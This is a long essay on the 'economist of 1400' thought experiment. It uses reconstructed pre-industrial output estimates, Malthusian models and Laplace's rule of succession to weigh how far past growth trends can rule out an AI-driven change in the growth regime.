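# The economist of 1400: what growth before the Industrial Revolution shows about forecasting growth with AI

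## The thought experiment and the terms it needs

The economist of 1400 is a thought experiment about forecasting economic growth. An imaginary economist in 1400 sees that the world economy has hardly grown for many centuries and forecasts that this will continue. The forecast is fairly accurate for about three hundred years. Then the Industrial Revolution begins, and by 2000 the world produces hundreds of times what it did in 1400, when the economist expected output to roughly double or triple. The thought experiment matters to people who study artificial intelligence (AI) because the standard growth forecasts today also extend a long, steady trend, and some researchers think AI could end it.

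Nobody in 1400 could have made this forecast, because there were no economists in the modern sense and no statistics of output. Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo developed classical economics between 1798 and 1817, according to *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, a chapter on economic life before industry. The figures that scholars now use for 1400 are rough modern reconstructions. In the thought experiment, the economist has a record that no one had at the time, so that we can see what forecast a sensible reading of it would have produced.

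Other versions change the date and the audience. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Tom Davidson (2021), then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used economists of a thousand years ago. Davidson doubted that people who saw the economy change so slowly could have imagined how industry and invention would let it double every thirty years. In a 2023 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson went back further, to hunter-gatherers who knew only the fifty people in their group. They would have thought anyone mad who told them of empires, pyramids and markets where strangers hand over food for bits of metal. The people in those markets would have thought the same of anyone who told them about air travel. In every version, everything these people had seen or heard of supported a forecast of little change, and the forecast was wrong. The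 version set in 1400 has the advantage that one can put numbers on it.

### Six hundred years at a tenth of a percent

Output is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. For the whole world, economists call it gross world product, or GWP. Income per person is output divided by population, so output can double because there are twice as many people, because each person earns twice as much, or through some mixture of the two. Income per person can stay flat for centuries while total output grows, if the population grows just as fast.

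Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. If output starts at Y and grows at a rate g each year, after t years it is Y × (1 + g)^t. The doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate, so output doubles in about 700 years at 0.1% and about 23 years at 3%. Extrapolation means forecasting by assuming that a past pattern continues. The economist of 1400 extrapolates exponential growth at a very low rate.

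*Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long, 1998), by the Berkeley economist J. Bradford De Long, estimates that world output rose from 18.5 billion dollars in the year 1 to 44.9 billion in 1400, at 1990 prices, or about 0.06% a year. Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish* quotes a slightly higher figure from The Economist, 0.1% a year over the seventeen centuries before 1700, and De Long's numbers for that longer period agree with it. Compared with the 0.06% average up to 1400, an economist of that year who forecast growth of 0.1% a year would have been mildly optimistic, and a forecast of 0.2% would have been bold.

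The table below sets both forecasts against De Long's estimates, with output in 1400 counted as 1.

| Year | Forecast at 0.1% | Forecast at 0.2% | De Long, without adjustment for new goods | De Long, preferred series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1600 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1700 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1800 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 12 | 25 |
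| 2000 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 230 | 913 |

De Long's two series diverge after 1800 because the preferred one includes a further fourfold gain in income to account for goods that nobody could buy in 1800 at any price. De Long calls the size of that adjustment somewhat arbitrary, but the economist's figure for 2000 is far too small with either series. It is too small by a factor of about 70 with the bold forecast and the lower series, and by a factor of about 500 with the cautious forecast and the preferred series.

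By 1700 the world produced about a fifth more than the 0.2% forecast implied, which is a small miss after three hundred years. Output was about two thirds above the 0.1% forecast, but that gap opened too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime. Growth between 1400 and 1700 averaged 0.27% a year in De Long's series, which adds 14% to output over fifty years, compared with 5% under the 0.1% forecast. The economist could also have attributed part of the difference to an expected recovery from the Black Death, which had cut the population shortly before 1400. The error in the eighteenth century is harder to excuse, because by 1800 output was 75% above even the 0.2% forecast, and after that neither forecast is useful.

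The composition of growth changed as well as its speed. From 1400 to 1700 population rose by about 74% and income per person by about 28%, so most of the extra output came from extra people. From 1700 to 2000, in De Long's lower series, population and income per person each rose about tenfold.

A growth regime is a long period in which growth keeps roughly the same rate and the same causes. A regime change is a lasting shift from one regime to another, whether faster or slower. A run of good harvests or a recovery from plague can lift growth for a generation without being a regime change, because the underlying causes stay the same. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2018) writes that growth was slow, intermittent and reversible for about 97% of recorded history, and became sustained only with the Industrial Revolution. The economist of 1400 extrapolated correctly within a regime but could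 not tell from the trend when it would end.

### The Malthusian economy

A good forecaster would also want to know the reason for the trend, which economists didn't work out until Malthus. A Malthusian economy is one in which better technology ends up supporting more people instead of richer ones.

Suppose the farmers of a valley adopt a better plough. The same fields yield more grain, and for a while everyone eats better. Better-fed families have more children, and fewer of those children die, so the population grows. The amount of land stays the same, so each family works a smaller plot. Each additional worker still raises the total harvest, but by less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. Food per person therefore falls until births no longer exceed deaths. By then the valley has more people, but income per person is back to what it was before the new plough.

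*The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* derives all this from three assumptions: births rise with living standards, deaths fall with them, and living standards fall as population rises. The income at which births equal deaths is called the "subsistence" income. It can be well above what people need to survive, though many readers take the name to mean permanent famine. In England, an unskilled farm labourer's daily wage bought about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and about nine in 1650. Both wages count as subsistence because population was stable at both dates, yet two pounds a day would have kept a labourer alive and fit for work. The model allows for such differences. Anything that raises deaths at a given income, such as war or disease, leaves fewer people to share the land and so makes the survivors richer. Peace and better hygiene make people poorer by allowing the population to grow.

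A small amount of algebra shows why technology drops out. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, write income per worker as

y = (AX / L)^α

where A is the level of technology, X the fixed amount of land, L the number of workers, and α a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much land matters to production. Parents spend a fixed share γ of their income on raising children, and each child costs ρ, so the number of surviving children per adult is γy/ρ. Population holds steady when that number is exactly one, which happens when y = ρ/γ. Technology does not appear in this expression at all. It appears in the one for population, which settles at a level proportional to A.

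If α is one half, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling technology raises income per worker by 41%. The population then grows towards twice its original size, and with more workers on the land, income per worker falls to 19% above its old level in the next generation, then 9%, then 4%. A plague also raises income per worker, by reducing the number of workers, and income then slowly returns to its old level as the population recovers.

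Ashraf and Galor also tested the theory by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They used when each region took up farming as a proxy for its level of technology, since an earlier start gave a society longer to build on it. Places with better technology or more productive land had markedly denser populations, but their incomes were not significantly higher. The estimated effects on income were about a tenth the size of those on density. Evidence on incomes that far back is scarce, so the density result is more reliable.

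Slow population growth is another sign that scarcity limited how many people there were. In text added to Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of the *Estimates of World GDP*, De Long notes that the world's population grew by 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and 1345, while a pre-industrial population with plenty of food and land can grow by about 2.5% a year, as European settlers in the Americas did. He attributes the difference to a shortage of resources.

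The mechanism explains flat incomes but does not by itself explain why total output grew so slowly, because in a Malthusian economy population, and output with it, can grow as fast as technology allows. Output grew slowly because technology also improved very slowly. *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* finds no visible advance in English production methods between 1200 and 1650. The forecast of 1400 therefore depended on both slow invention and population growth that absorbed the gains, and the Industrial Revolution eventually ended both conditions. Malthus and Ricardo set out the theory just as this change was beginning, though sustained gains in English wages began only in the 1820s.

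### Two percent a year since 1870

The modern trend to compare with 1400 is growth in income per person in frontier economies, the countries with the highest levels of technology and income, which cannot grow by copying others. The usual example is the United States, where output per person has risen by about 1.9% a year since 1870, as Wynne and Derr calculate for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*. At that rate, output per person in 2024 is about eighteen times its 1870 level. Two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification, the internal combustion engine and the computer did not shift the long-run rate. Growth has been less steady in England and in Western Europe as a whole, as Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*.

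The steadiness of growth is odd given how much technology has improved. The economist Charles Jones observes that a desktop computer now holds about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) nonetheless thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, though with long delays wherever some essential task still needs a person. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) offers a less hopeful reading of the same record. It suggests that all the inventions since the 1870s may have been needed just to keep growth at 2%, in which case AI might be the next invention that keeps it there.

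Anyone who forecasts growth of 2% a year to the end of the century is extrapolating from past growth, as the economist of 1400 did. The modern forecaster has far better data, but the record covers only a century and a half, compared with millennia of slow growth before 1400. The medieval forecast went on looking reasonable for about twice as long as the modern record.

Estimates of how AI will change the growth trend vary enormously. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects perhaps 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year over the next few years, the investment manager ARK Invest considers 7% growth plausible, and the research group Epoch AI has suggested that rates could pass 20% under certain conditions. Davidson calls the far end explosive growth, meaning that world output grows by 30% a year or more, about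 ten times the recent rate, and doubles every two to three years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, also examine whether AI could speed growth up about tenfold, a change they liken to the Industrial Revolution. The earlier rise in growth from 0.1% a year to the past century's 3% or so was proportionally larger, but it took some two hundred years.

People hold four views on whether the case of 1400 should make anyone take the higher numbers more seriously. The most modest is that steady growth in the past can never rule out a change of growth regime, especially while nobody is sure why growth sped up before. The second is that the economist misread the record, because growth had been accelerating for thousands of years. Its supporters can cite AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which finds that a constant rate fits De Long's figures poorly.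 The third is that growth moves through separate phases with fairly abrupt transitions. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* fits this view better than the second, because it found very little support for smooth acceleration in the pre-modern data. The fourth is that the case is little evidence about AI either way, because a failed forecast about a medieval farming economy doesn't show what AI can or can't do in a modern one.

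## What is known about growth before 1800

Judging whether growth accelerated for thousands of years or moved in separate phases requires figures for world output before 1800, which nobody at the time collected. Modern censuses began only in the late eighteenth century, and just ten countries had official estimates of national income before the Second World War. Scholars have had to reconstruct the earlier figures, and their choices affect what we think the economist of 1400 would have seen.

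### How scholars estimate world output

Every series multiplies an estimate of population by an estimate of average income. For 1400, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) multiplies 350 million people by an average income of 541 dollars a year, at 1990 prices, and gets about 190 billion dollars.

Most of the population figures go back to one book, the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. A few ancient states, including China and Rome, counted their people, but for most places and dates McEvedy and Jones relied on older estimates and informed guesses. "We haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often," they wrote, as quoted in Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). For the time before 10,000 BC, they reasoned partly from the population density of present-day gorillas. *We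 Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, a critique of how economists use the book, calls its figures before 1500 "little more than guesses" for most countries.

Other published series rarely differ from the *Atlas* by more than 30%, but this is only limited evidence that its figures are accurate, because the series share sources. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, compared six population datasets and found that few if any were independent. Most adjust earlier estimates, and McEvedy and Jones themselves relied on work from the 1940s. HYDE, a database of historical population and land use, has an estimated margin of error of 25% either way for 1700 and 75% for the year 1. Linear interpolation between those margins gives about a third for 1400.

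Income is even harder to estimate. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated it for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and for a series of later dates. Roodman starts from Maddison's values and fills in the years between by assuming that income rose and fell with population.

De Long instead inferred income per person from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, an extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about 1,165 dollars more income per person. De Long applied that relationship to earlier centuries, on the Malthusian reasoning that better-fed people multiply faster. Roodman doubts that it can be carried back so far, because it comes from a period when much of the world was leaving the Malthusian economy. The two methods disagree about whether income rose or fell between the years 1 and 1000. Maddison's estimates fall from 467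 dollars to 453 over that period, then rise to 566 by 1500. De Long's method gives a rise from 404 dollars to 494, then to 512 by 1500.

De Long also published a version closer to Maddison's approach, in which income stays at bare subsistence until 1500. The table below gives the annual percentage growth in world output that each series implies.

| Period | Roodman | De Long | De Long, constant income before 1500 |
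|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1100 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 1100–1200 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| 1200–1300 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| 1300–1400 | −0.05 | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| 1400–1500 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 1500–1600 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 1600–1700 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The fastest-growing century before 1700 is the fifteenth in Roodman's series, the fourteenth in De Long's and the sixteenth in the constant-income version, and each result depends heavily on the method. The constant-income version speeds up after 1500 because it assumes that income starts rising then. De Long's main series shows world output growing by 40% between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death, while population fell by 3%. This is because De Long smoothed population growth over neighbouring periods before converting it into income, so the rapid population growth between 1400 and 1600 raised his estimate of income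 in 1400.

These estimates are still the standard ones. AI Impacts fitted its growth curve to De Long's estimates without analysing them in depth, and De Long wrote in 2014 that they were due for an update. Our World in Data's chart of world output since the year 1, last revised in July 2026, still draws on Maddison's 2010 database.

De Long's fourfold adjustment for new goods starts only in 1800. Roodman leaves it out, partly because the quality and variety of goods also improved in many places between 800 and 1800, by an unknown amount. Incomes before 1800 may therefore have been less flat than any of these series implies.

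### The growth rate for 1400

Davidson reads Roodman's data as showing that growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. If so, the economist of 1400 lived at the start of a marked acceleration. But the 1400 figure, 0.37% a year, is an average for the following century and is weak evidence.

Growth had already passed 0.3% in the eleventh century, when it was 0.31% by Roodman's figures. After 1500 the rate falls for two centuries, and it does not rise above 0.3% and stay there until after 1700.

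Of the 0.37%, population growth makes up about 0.22 percentage points and income growth about 0.14. The population growth estimate combines two sources, using McEvedy and Jones's figure of 350 million people in 1400 and Maddison's figure of 438 million in 1500. Using De Long's figure of 425 million for 1500 instead would lower the growth rate by 0.03 percentage points.

The income growth is mostly a result of how Roodman interpolated between estimates. Roodman had a value for 1000 and a value for 1500, and divided the rise between them in proportion to population growth, so any century with fast population growth also gets fast income growth. Spreading the same rise evenly over the five centuries would give income growth of 0.06% a year after 1400 and total growth of 0.29%, just under the threshold. Roodman also points out that the rule probably gets the plague's effect on income wrong. In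 the series, income falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, from 551 to 541 dollars, whereas historians think that Europeans grew richer after the Black Death. If the world's average income in 1400 was higher than 541 dollars, it grew less between 1400 and 1500 than the series shows.

Recovery from the plague accounts for some of the rest, though how much depends on what counts as recovery. World output in the series fell from 198 billion dollars in 1300 to 190 billion in 1400, then rose to 274 billion in 1500. Only about a tenth of that rise went to regaining the 1300 level. But the plague also prevented growth in the fourteenth century, and some of the fifteenth century's growth made up for that. Over the two centuries together, output grew by 0.16% a year, less than half the rate that Davidson's date is based on and about the same as the average since 1000.

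All of this assumes the population figures are right. If the population in 1400 was 10% higher than the *Atlas* figure, and the figure for 1500 is right, annual growth over the century was 0.1 percentage points lower than calculated. A 10% error is well within HYDE's margin of error. I would not be surprised if the true rate were 0.2% or 0.4%.

### England after the Black Death

England has much better records. Wage records survive from the thirteenth century, and manorial documents give some idea of the size of the population. Three groups of researchers have used this material to date the beginning of growth, and their dates differ by more than five hundred years.

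Stephen Broadberry and co-authors, in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015), added up the output of farming, industry and services and divided the total by population. They found that output per person in England grew by about 0.2% a year between 1270 and 1700, with the strongest growth just after the Black Death and in the later seventeenth century. On this measure, slow growth was under way from the start of the record.

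Gregory Clark compiled the real wages (wages adjusted for prices) of English workers. Unskilled building workers' real wages rose strongly between 1300 and 1450, fell back by 1600, recovered somewhat in the seventeenth century and stagnated in the eighteenth. They began a sharp and lasting rise only after 1800. Clark also estimated productivity, which is the amount an economy produces from given quantities of land, labour and capital, by averaging changes in wages, rents and returns on capital. By this estimate, English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Clark conceded that the swings in the series, if real, were "quite inexplicable". Few other measures show the same lack of growth. The economic historian Robert Allen, for instance, estimates that productivity in farming was 162% higher in 1850 than in 1500.

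Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, tried to separate gains in productivity from the effects of plague. They begin with the demand for labour:

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

Here W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land and L is the number of workers. The number α measures how strongly wages fall when more workers share the same land. Given W, L and α, we can work out A, because it accounts for any change in wages that the change in the number of workers doesn't explain.

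They estimated α using the Black Death, which reached England in 1348. The plague killed people for reasons unrelated to wages, so the change in wages that followed shows how a loss of workers affects wages. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and skipped the 1350s because a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their old level. This gave an α of 0.70.

This explains how wages could rise without any improvement in methods. After the plague, England had the same fields and far fewer people to work them. The survivors could leave the poorest soil, turn some cropland over to sheep and cattle, and bargain with landlords who were short of workers. With α at 0.70, halving the number of workers raises the wage by 62% and lowers total output by about a fifth. Someone who watched only wages would therefore have thought the economy was doing very well while total output was in a long depression.

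The recorded rise in daily wages was larger, 161% between 1270 and 1440. One likely reason is that people worked fewer days a year, which made labour scarcer still. Using Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's estimate of days worked, Bouscasse and colleagues put the rise in yearly income at 70%. How much the working year changed is still disputed.

Between 1300 and 1450, England's population fell by half as plague kept returning, and wages rose. Between 1450 and 1600, the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, wages would have been higher in 1630 than in 1300, because the population was nearly the same. From the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, a sign that productivity was growing.

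Their estimates put productivity growth at zero before 1600, at 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and at 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The conclusion holds with other wage series and with Broadberry's population figures. The exact date when growth began is less certain. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that it began before 1640 is only 59%, although the fuller versions point more clearly to 1600. The search for a break also covered only 1550 to 1800, so it could not have found one in, say, 1450.

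The three dates conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different quantities. Output per person rose after the Black Death largely because there were fewer people, which can explain Broadberry's early growth without any gain in productivity. Wages stagnated in the eighteenth century, although productivity was rising, because the population was also growing quickly. I think Bouscasse and colleagues are the best guide to when people began to get more out of the same land and labour, which they date to two centuries after the economist's forecast.

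French incomes followed a similar course. In the series Roodman uses, which relies on wages and prices from sources such as the building accounts of Chartres Cathedral, income per person rose 26% between 1300 and 1400. In 1820 it was only 1% higher than in 1400.

High wages could last a long time in such an economy. The arithmetic in the previous section implied that most of the gain would disappear within a few generations, but in England the process was much slower. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of income added only 3 to 6 percentage points to population growth per decade, and that wages took more than a century to lose half of what a plague had added. This slow response also allows long booms. In their model, productivity growth of 3% a decade is enough to double wages eventually, and if that growth stops, wages take centuries to fall back. They suggest that this happened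 in Song China and in the golden age of Holland. An observer in 1400 who saw a country getting richer for several generations therefore had little reason to think that the growth would last.

### How far back modern growth can go

We can set a limit on early growth without relying on medieval estimates, because people must have had enough to live on. The development economist Lant Pritchett used this argument in *Divergence, Big Time* (1997), a paper on the gap between rich and poor countries. Pritchett reasoned that if today's poorest countries had grown as fast as the rich ones since 1870, their people would have had too little to survive in 1870, so their growth must have been slower.

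The same reasoning works for the whole world before 1820. In Roodman's series, average income that year was 712 dollars, and Maddison's figure for subsistence is 400. If income had been growing at 1.9% a year, the modern American rate, it would have been 400 dollars only 31 years earlier, in about 1789, and before that people would have starved. Even growth of 0.2% a year could have lasted no longer than about 290 years. The subsistence figure is a convention and may be too high, but at 1.9% growth, cutting it to 200 dollars adds only 37 years.

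Population allows a similar check. The world had roughly a billion people in 1820. If that number had always grown by 1% a year, close to the present rate, the world would have had about four million people in the 1260s. England alone probably had more than that before the Black Death.

Growth at modern rates must therefore be recent. The argument is weaker against slow growth, since income could have risen by 0.03% a year for well over a thousand years without starting below subsistence. It also doesn't establish whether the growth rate was slow and constant or gradually rising.

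### Which facts are firm

Growth in world output has accelerated greatly, beyond reasonable doubt. In Roodman's series, output grew by about 2.3% a year between 1820 and 2019, compared with less than 0.1% a year between the years 1 and 1500. The modern rate would fall to 0.1% only if output in 1820 had been about eighty times his estimate, and none of the errors discussed here is nearly that large. Most growth in output before 1800 was very likely population growth.

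It is unclear whether growth was already speeding up before 1500. In the series De Long uses, population grew by 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and by 0.06% a year between the year 1 and 1500. But if 255 million people were alive in the year 1 instead of 170 million, which is within HYDE's margin of error, the later rate was only 0.03% and growth had slowed. The earliest estimates are also doubtful. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* traces those for 10,000 BC to 400 BC in Michael Kremer's widely used series, which De Long also uses, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. A critic in the discussion below that essay largely accepted that the figures for the year 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show a trend, but added that discarding them doesn't make constant growth any more likely.

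The English evidence cannot settle the matter either. England had less than 1% of the world's people even in the mid-eighteenth century, and the earliest estimates of its productivity, Clark's, begin in 1209. Kremer's population figures imply that worldwide productivity grew by about 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500. Bouscasse and colleagues' best estimate for England over the same period is zero growth, plus or minus one percentage point a decade, so their data fit Kremer's slow growth about as well as no growth.

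## First view: steady growth in the past cannot rule out a change

Doubts about medieval figures matter less to the first view than to its rivals, because it relies only on the firmest fact in the record, that world output grows far faster now than it did before 1700. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who prompted Davidson's investigation at Open Philanthropy, similarly argues that another large rise in growth is plausible whether past growth accelerated continuously or moved in phases, though the case is somewhat weaker with phases.

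Davidson calls this view the ignorance story. As premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows.

1. Growth in world output has sped up greatly in the past.
2. Economists have no agreed explanation of that rise, or of why growth in the frontier economies has been so steady since about 1870.
3. Without an explanation, a steady record cannot show that the causes of another rise are absent.
4. So nobody should rule out another large rise, even in this century.

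The conclusion is deliberately weak. It gives no date or cause for another rise in growth, and someone can accept it while thinking such a rise quite unlikely. It counts only against a forecaster who treats the steady record as proof that growth won't change, since growth rose in the nineteenth century despite a much longer steady record before 1400.

In support of the second premise, Davidson found that theorists have had great trouble explaining why growth should stay constant, despite how much economists have written about growth. Technical progress makes further progress easier, because a richer society can spend more on research, and also harder, because people tend to make the easy discoveries first. Growth speeds up if the first effect is stronger and fades if the second is. Steady growth requires the two effects to balance exactly, and most models give no reason to expect that.

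Davidson puts a weight of about 75% on the explanation that growth has been steady because the number of researchers grew exponentially, which made up for ideas becoming harder to find. That increase in researchers depended on a growing population, and the United Nations expects population growth to slow a good deal this century. So even the leading explanation of steady growth implies that it will not last, although it predicts that growth will slow.

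Many long-run forecasts exclude a change by construction. One family of statistical models that Davidson examined writes the growth of income per person in year t as

g_t = μ + u_t

where μ is a fixed long-run average and u_t is a fluctuation that averages out to zero. Growth can stray from μ for years, but it always comes back. In the two applications Davidson looked at, the average to 2100 was about 2% with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Growth of 30% would then be more than 25 standard deviations from the mean, which amounts to saying that it cannot happen. That result comes from assuming a fixed average. Davidson points out that such a model would find a fixed average even in data that plainly accelerated.

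The same equation would have misled the economist of 1400. In Roodman's series, growth over the four centuries before 1400 averaged 0.11% a year, with a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points between centuries. Twentieth-century growth of 3% a year would have been about 17 standard deviations above that average.

Expert opinion is harder to dismiss, because experts can allow for a break in the trend. In a 2018 survey by Christensen that Davidson relies on, economists expected income per person to grow by 2.1% a year to 2100 on average, and all put the chance of a rate above 6% below 10%. Davidson considers this the best evidence against explosive growth from the conventional side. However, the survey showed participants growth rates only for 1900 to 2000, and they rated their own expertise on the question at six out of ten.

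### Growth of 30% is far outside the observed range

No country has ever sustained growth near 30% a year. China averaged 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, largely by adopting technology that others had developed. This record makes 30% growth for the whole world seem impossible.

Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have failed before, since growth of 0.3% in 1400 was higher than any earlier rate, and so was growth of 3% shortly after 1900. An appendix to the same work adds that, by this reasoning, people in 1750 would have ruled out 3% and people in 5000 BC would have ruled out 0.3%. The figure for 1400 is uncertain, but the reply doesn't depend on it, because 3% was far above any rate that anyone before 1800 could have observed.

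The reply is weaker against a narrower objection about speed. In De Long's lower series, world output grew by about 0.26% a year in the seventeenth century, 0.57% in the eighteenth, 1.1% in the nineteenth and 3% in the twentieth. Each rate was about two to three times the one before. Reaching 30% by 2100 would take a tenfold rise within a century. Davidson concedes that this would be faster than any comparable increase in history, but answers that each tenfold rise has taken much less time than the one before. That answer assumes a pattern of acceleration, so it belongs to the second view, and someone who claims not to know how growth will change cannot use it. It also compares growth rates by their ratios, a method the economist Ben Jones objects to.

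People before 1800 had some evidence that fast growth was possible, since they could have seen populations multiply quickly after a plague or on newly settled land. Davidson grants this and points out that today some businesses already grow by 30% a year, and bacteria can double every ten minutes under ideal conditions. These examples show that fast growth is physically possible. But they are poor evidence about a whole economy, because a business that grows by 30% can hire workers and buy materials from the rest of the economy.

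It also matters how often the rule "growth will stay in its usual range" has failed. A forecaster in the year 400 or 900 who expected six more centuries of slow growth would have been right. We talk about the forecaster of 1400 because that one would have been wrong. The rule worked over most of recorded history, and its rare failures were enormous. Those failures are a good reason to give explosive growth a probability above zero, but they don't show how high it should be.

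### Putting a number on ignorance

One way to estimate a probability is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to whether the sun will rise tomorrow. As Davidson explains in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, we suppose that we know nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far. We assume that the chance of a sunrise is unknown but the same each day, start by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and update after each day.

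Applied to growth, the "event" is a regime change. After n periods without one, the rule puts the chance of a change in the next period at 1/(n + 2). The chance of no change in the next m periods is a product in which almost everything cancels:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The chance of at least one change is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

By this reckoning, an economist in 1400 who counted fourteen centuries of steady growth since the year 1 should have given the Industrial Revolution, or something equally disruptive, a 6/21 chance, or 29%, of happening in the six centuries to 2000. A forecaster today who counts fifteen steady decades since about 1870 should put the chance of a similar disruption in the next seven decades, roughly the rest of this century, at 7/23, or 30%.

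The two answers nearly agree because the rule depends almost entirely on how long the record is compared with the forecast, and the ratio of fourteen centuries to six is close to that of fifteen decades to seven. It makes no difference that one record covers medieval farming and the other covers industrial economies. The rule would also give 29% for a six-century forecast about anything else that had lasted fourteen centuries.

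The choice of period can distort the result too. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine a region with no earthquakes for ten years. The chance of an earthquake in the next decade is about 33% if we count the past decade as one trial, but 48% if we count it as ten yearly trials. Their corrected formula gives an event not yet seen in T years a t/(T + t) chance of happening in the next t years. For the two growth forecasts this gives 30% and 32%, so the choice of period hardly matters here.

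The starting assumption matters much more. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of a change in the first period, before any evidence comes in. Applied in the year 1, it would have given a 93% chance (14/15) of a regime change by 1400. Few people would accept that about growth, and Davidson calls the 50% "implausibly high" for the arrival of AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Replacing it with a chance of 1 in 300 for each year cut the estimated chance of such AI by 2036 from 20% to 4%, with the same history.

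We can make the same correction for growth. If the chance of a change in the first period is 1/k, and everything else stays as in Laplace's rule, the formula becomes m/(n + m + k − 1).

| Assumed chance of a change in the first period | Change by 2000, judged in 1400 | Change in the next seven decades, judged today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 29% | 30% |
| 1 in 10 | 21% | 23% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 6% |
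| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.7% |

The history of growth is the same in every row. The choice of start date also changes the result. If the economist of 1400 had counted quiet centuries from 5000 BC, Laplace's own version would have given 8% instead of 29%. A modern forecaster could also count the changes that did happen. If the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution are counted as two regime changes in about 12,000 years, Sevilla and Erdil's formula for repeated events gives only about a 1% chance of another in the next seventy years.

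So the figures of 30% and 1% are both mostly assumptions. In every version, a finite run of quiet periods never brings the chance of a change down to zero, unless it was zero from the start. This is the ignorance story in mathematical form, and it is consistent with a chance of either 0.7% or 30%, since neither rules out a change.

### Slower growth is also a change

The calculation doesn't show whether growth would rise or fall, or by how much. A lasting fall in frontier growth from 2% to 1% would count as a regime change, as would a rise to 30%, and the argument from ignorance supports both possibilities. If we don't know why growth has held steady for a century and a half, we can't be sure that it won't fade. Davidson puts a probability of at least 25% on the world economy doubling only about every fifty years by 2100, which is growth of around 1.4% a year.

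Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that growth cannot continue at its present rate indefinitely. At 2% a year, the world economy after 8,200 years would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without going faster than light. Each atom would have to support several economies as large as the whole world's today. Karnofsky expects the present rate of growth to end in stagnation, in explosive growth that soon reaches physical limits, or in collapse.

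Karnofsky's follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, responds to readers who objected that output measures value, and that creativity could keep raising the quality of life without using more material. Energy may be the stricter limit. Karnofsky cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would match the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years. An economy could loosen that limit too, by getting more value from each unit of energy, but it would have to keep doing so for thousands of years.

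Even if we accept the limit, it is a long way off. At 2% growth, the world economy in 2100 would be a little over four times its present size, still far below the limit in Karnofsky's calculation. If steady growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it ending in a given century would be about 1%. With the energy limit of 25 centuries, the chance would be 4%. Spreading the chance evenly is as arbitrary as Laplace's prior, and these figures include slowdowns and collapses as well as explosions.

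The limit would not have helped an economist in 1400 predict the change. At 0.1% a year, growth could have continued for more than 160,000 years before the economy reached the size in Karnofsky's calculation, but that period of slow growth ended within about four centuries, for reasons unrelated to a shortage of atoms. The limit is also not evidence against explosive growth in this century, because even at 30% a year the economy would take about 600 years to reach that size.

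Karnofsky expects many readers to reply "call me in a few thousand years", and answers in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* mainly by putting recent growth in perspective. Growth of a few per cent a year has lasted for a couple of hundred years, a tiny part of human history, and people tend to overestimate how stable things are when they have been the same for generations. That is a fair reason to stop treating 2% growth as the natural state of an economy, but it doesn't make a change before 2100 any more likely than the other evidence suggests.

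### How much of Davidson's estimate comes from ignorance

In 2021 Davidson published probabilities for the rest of the century, defined by the growth of world income per person.

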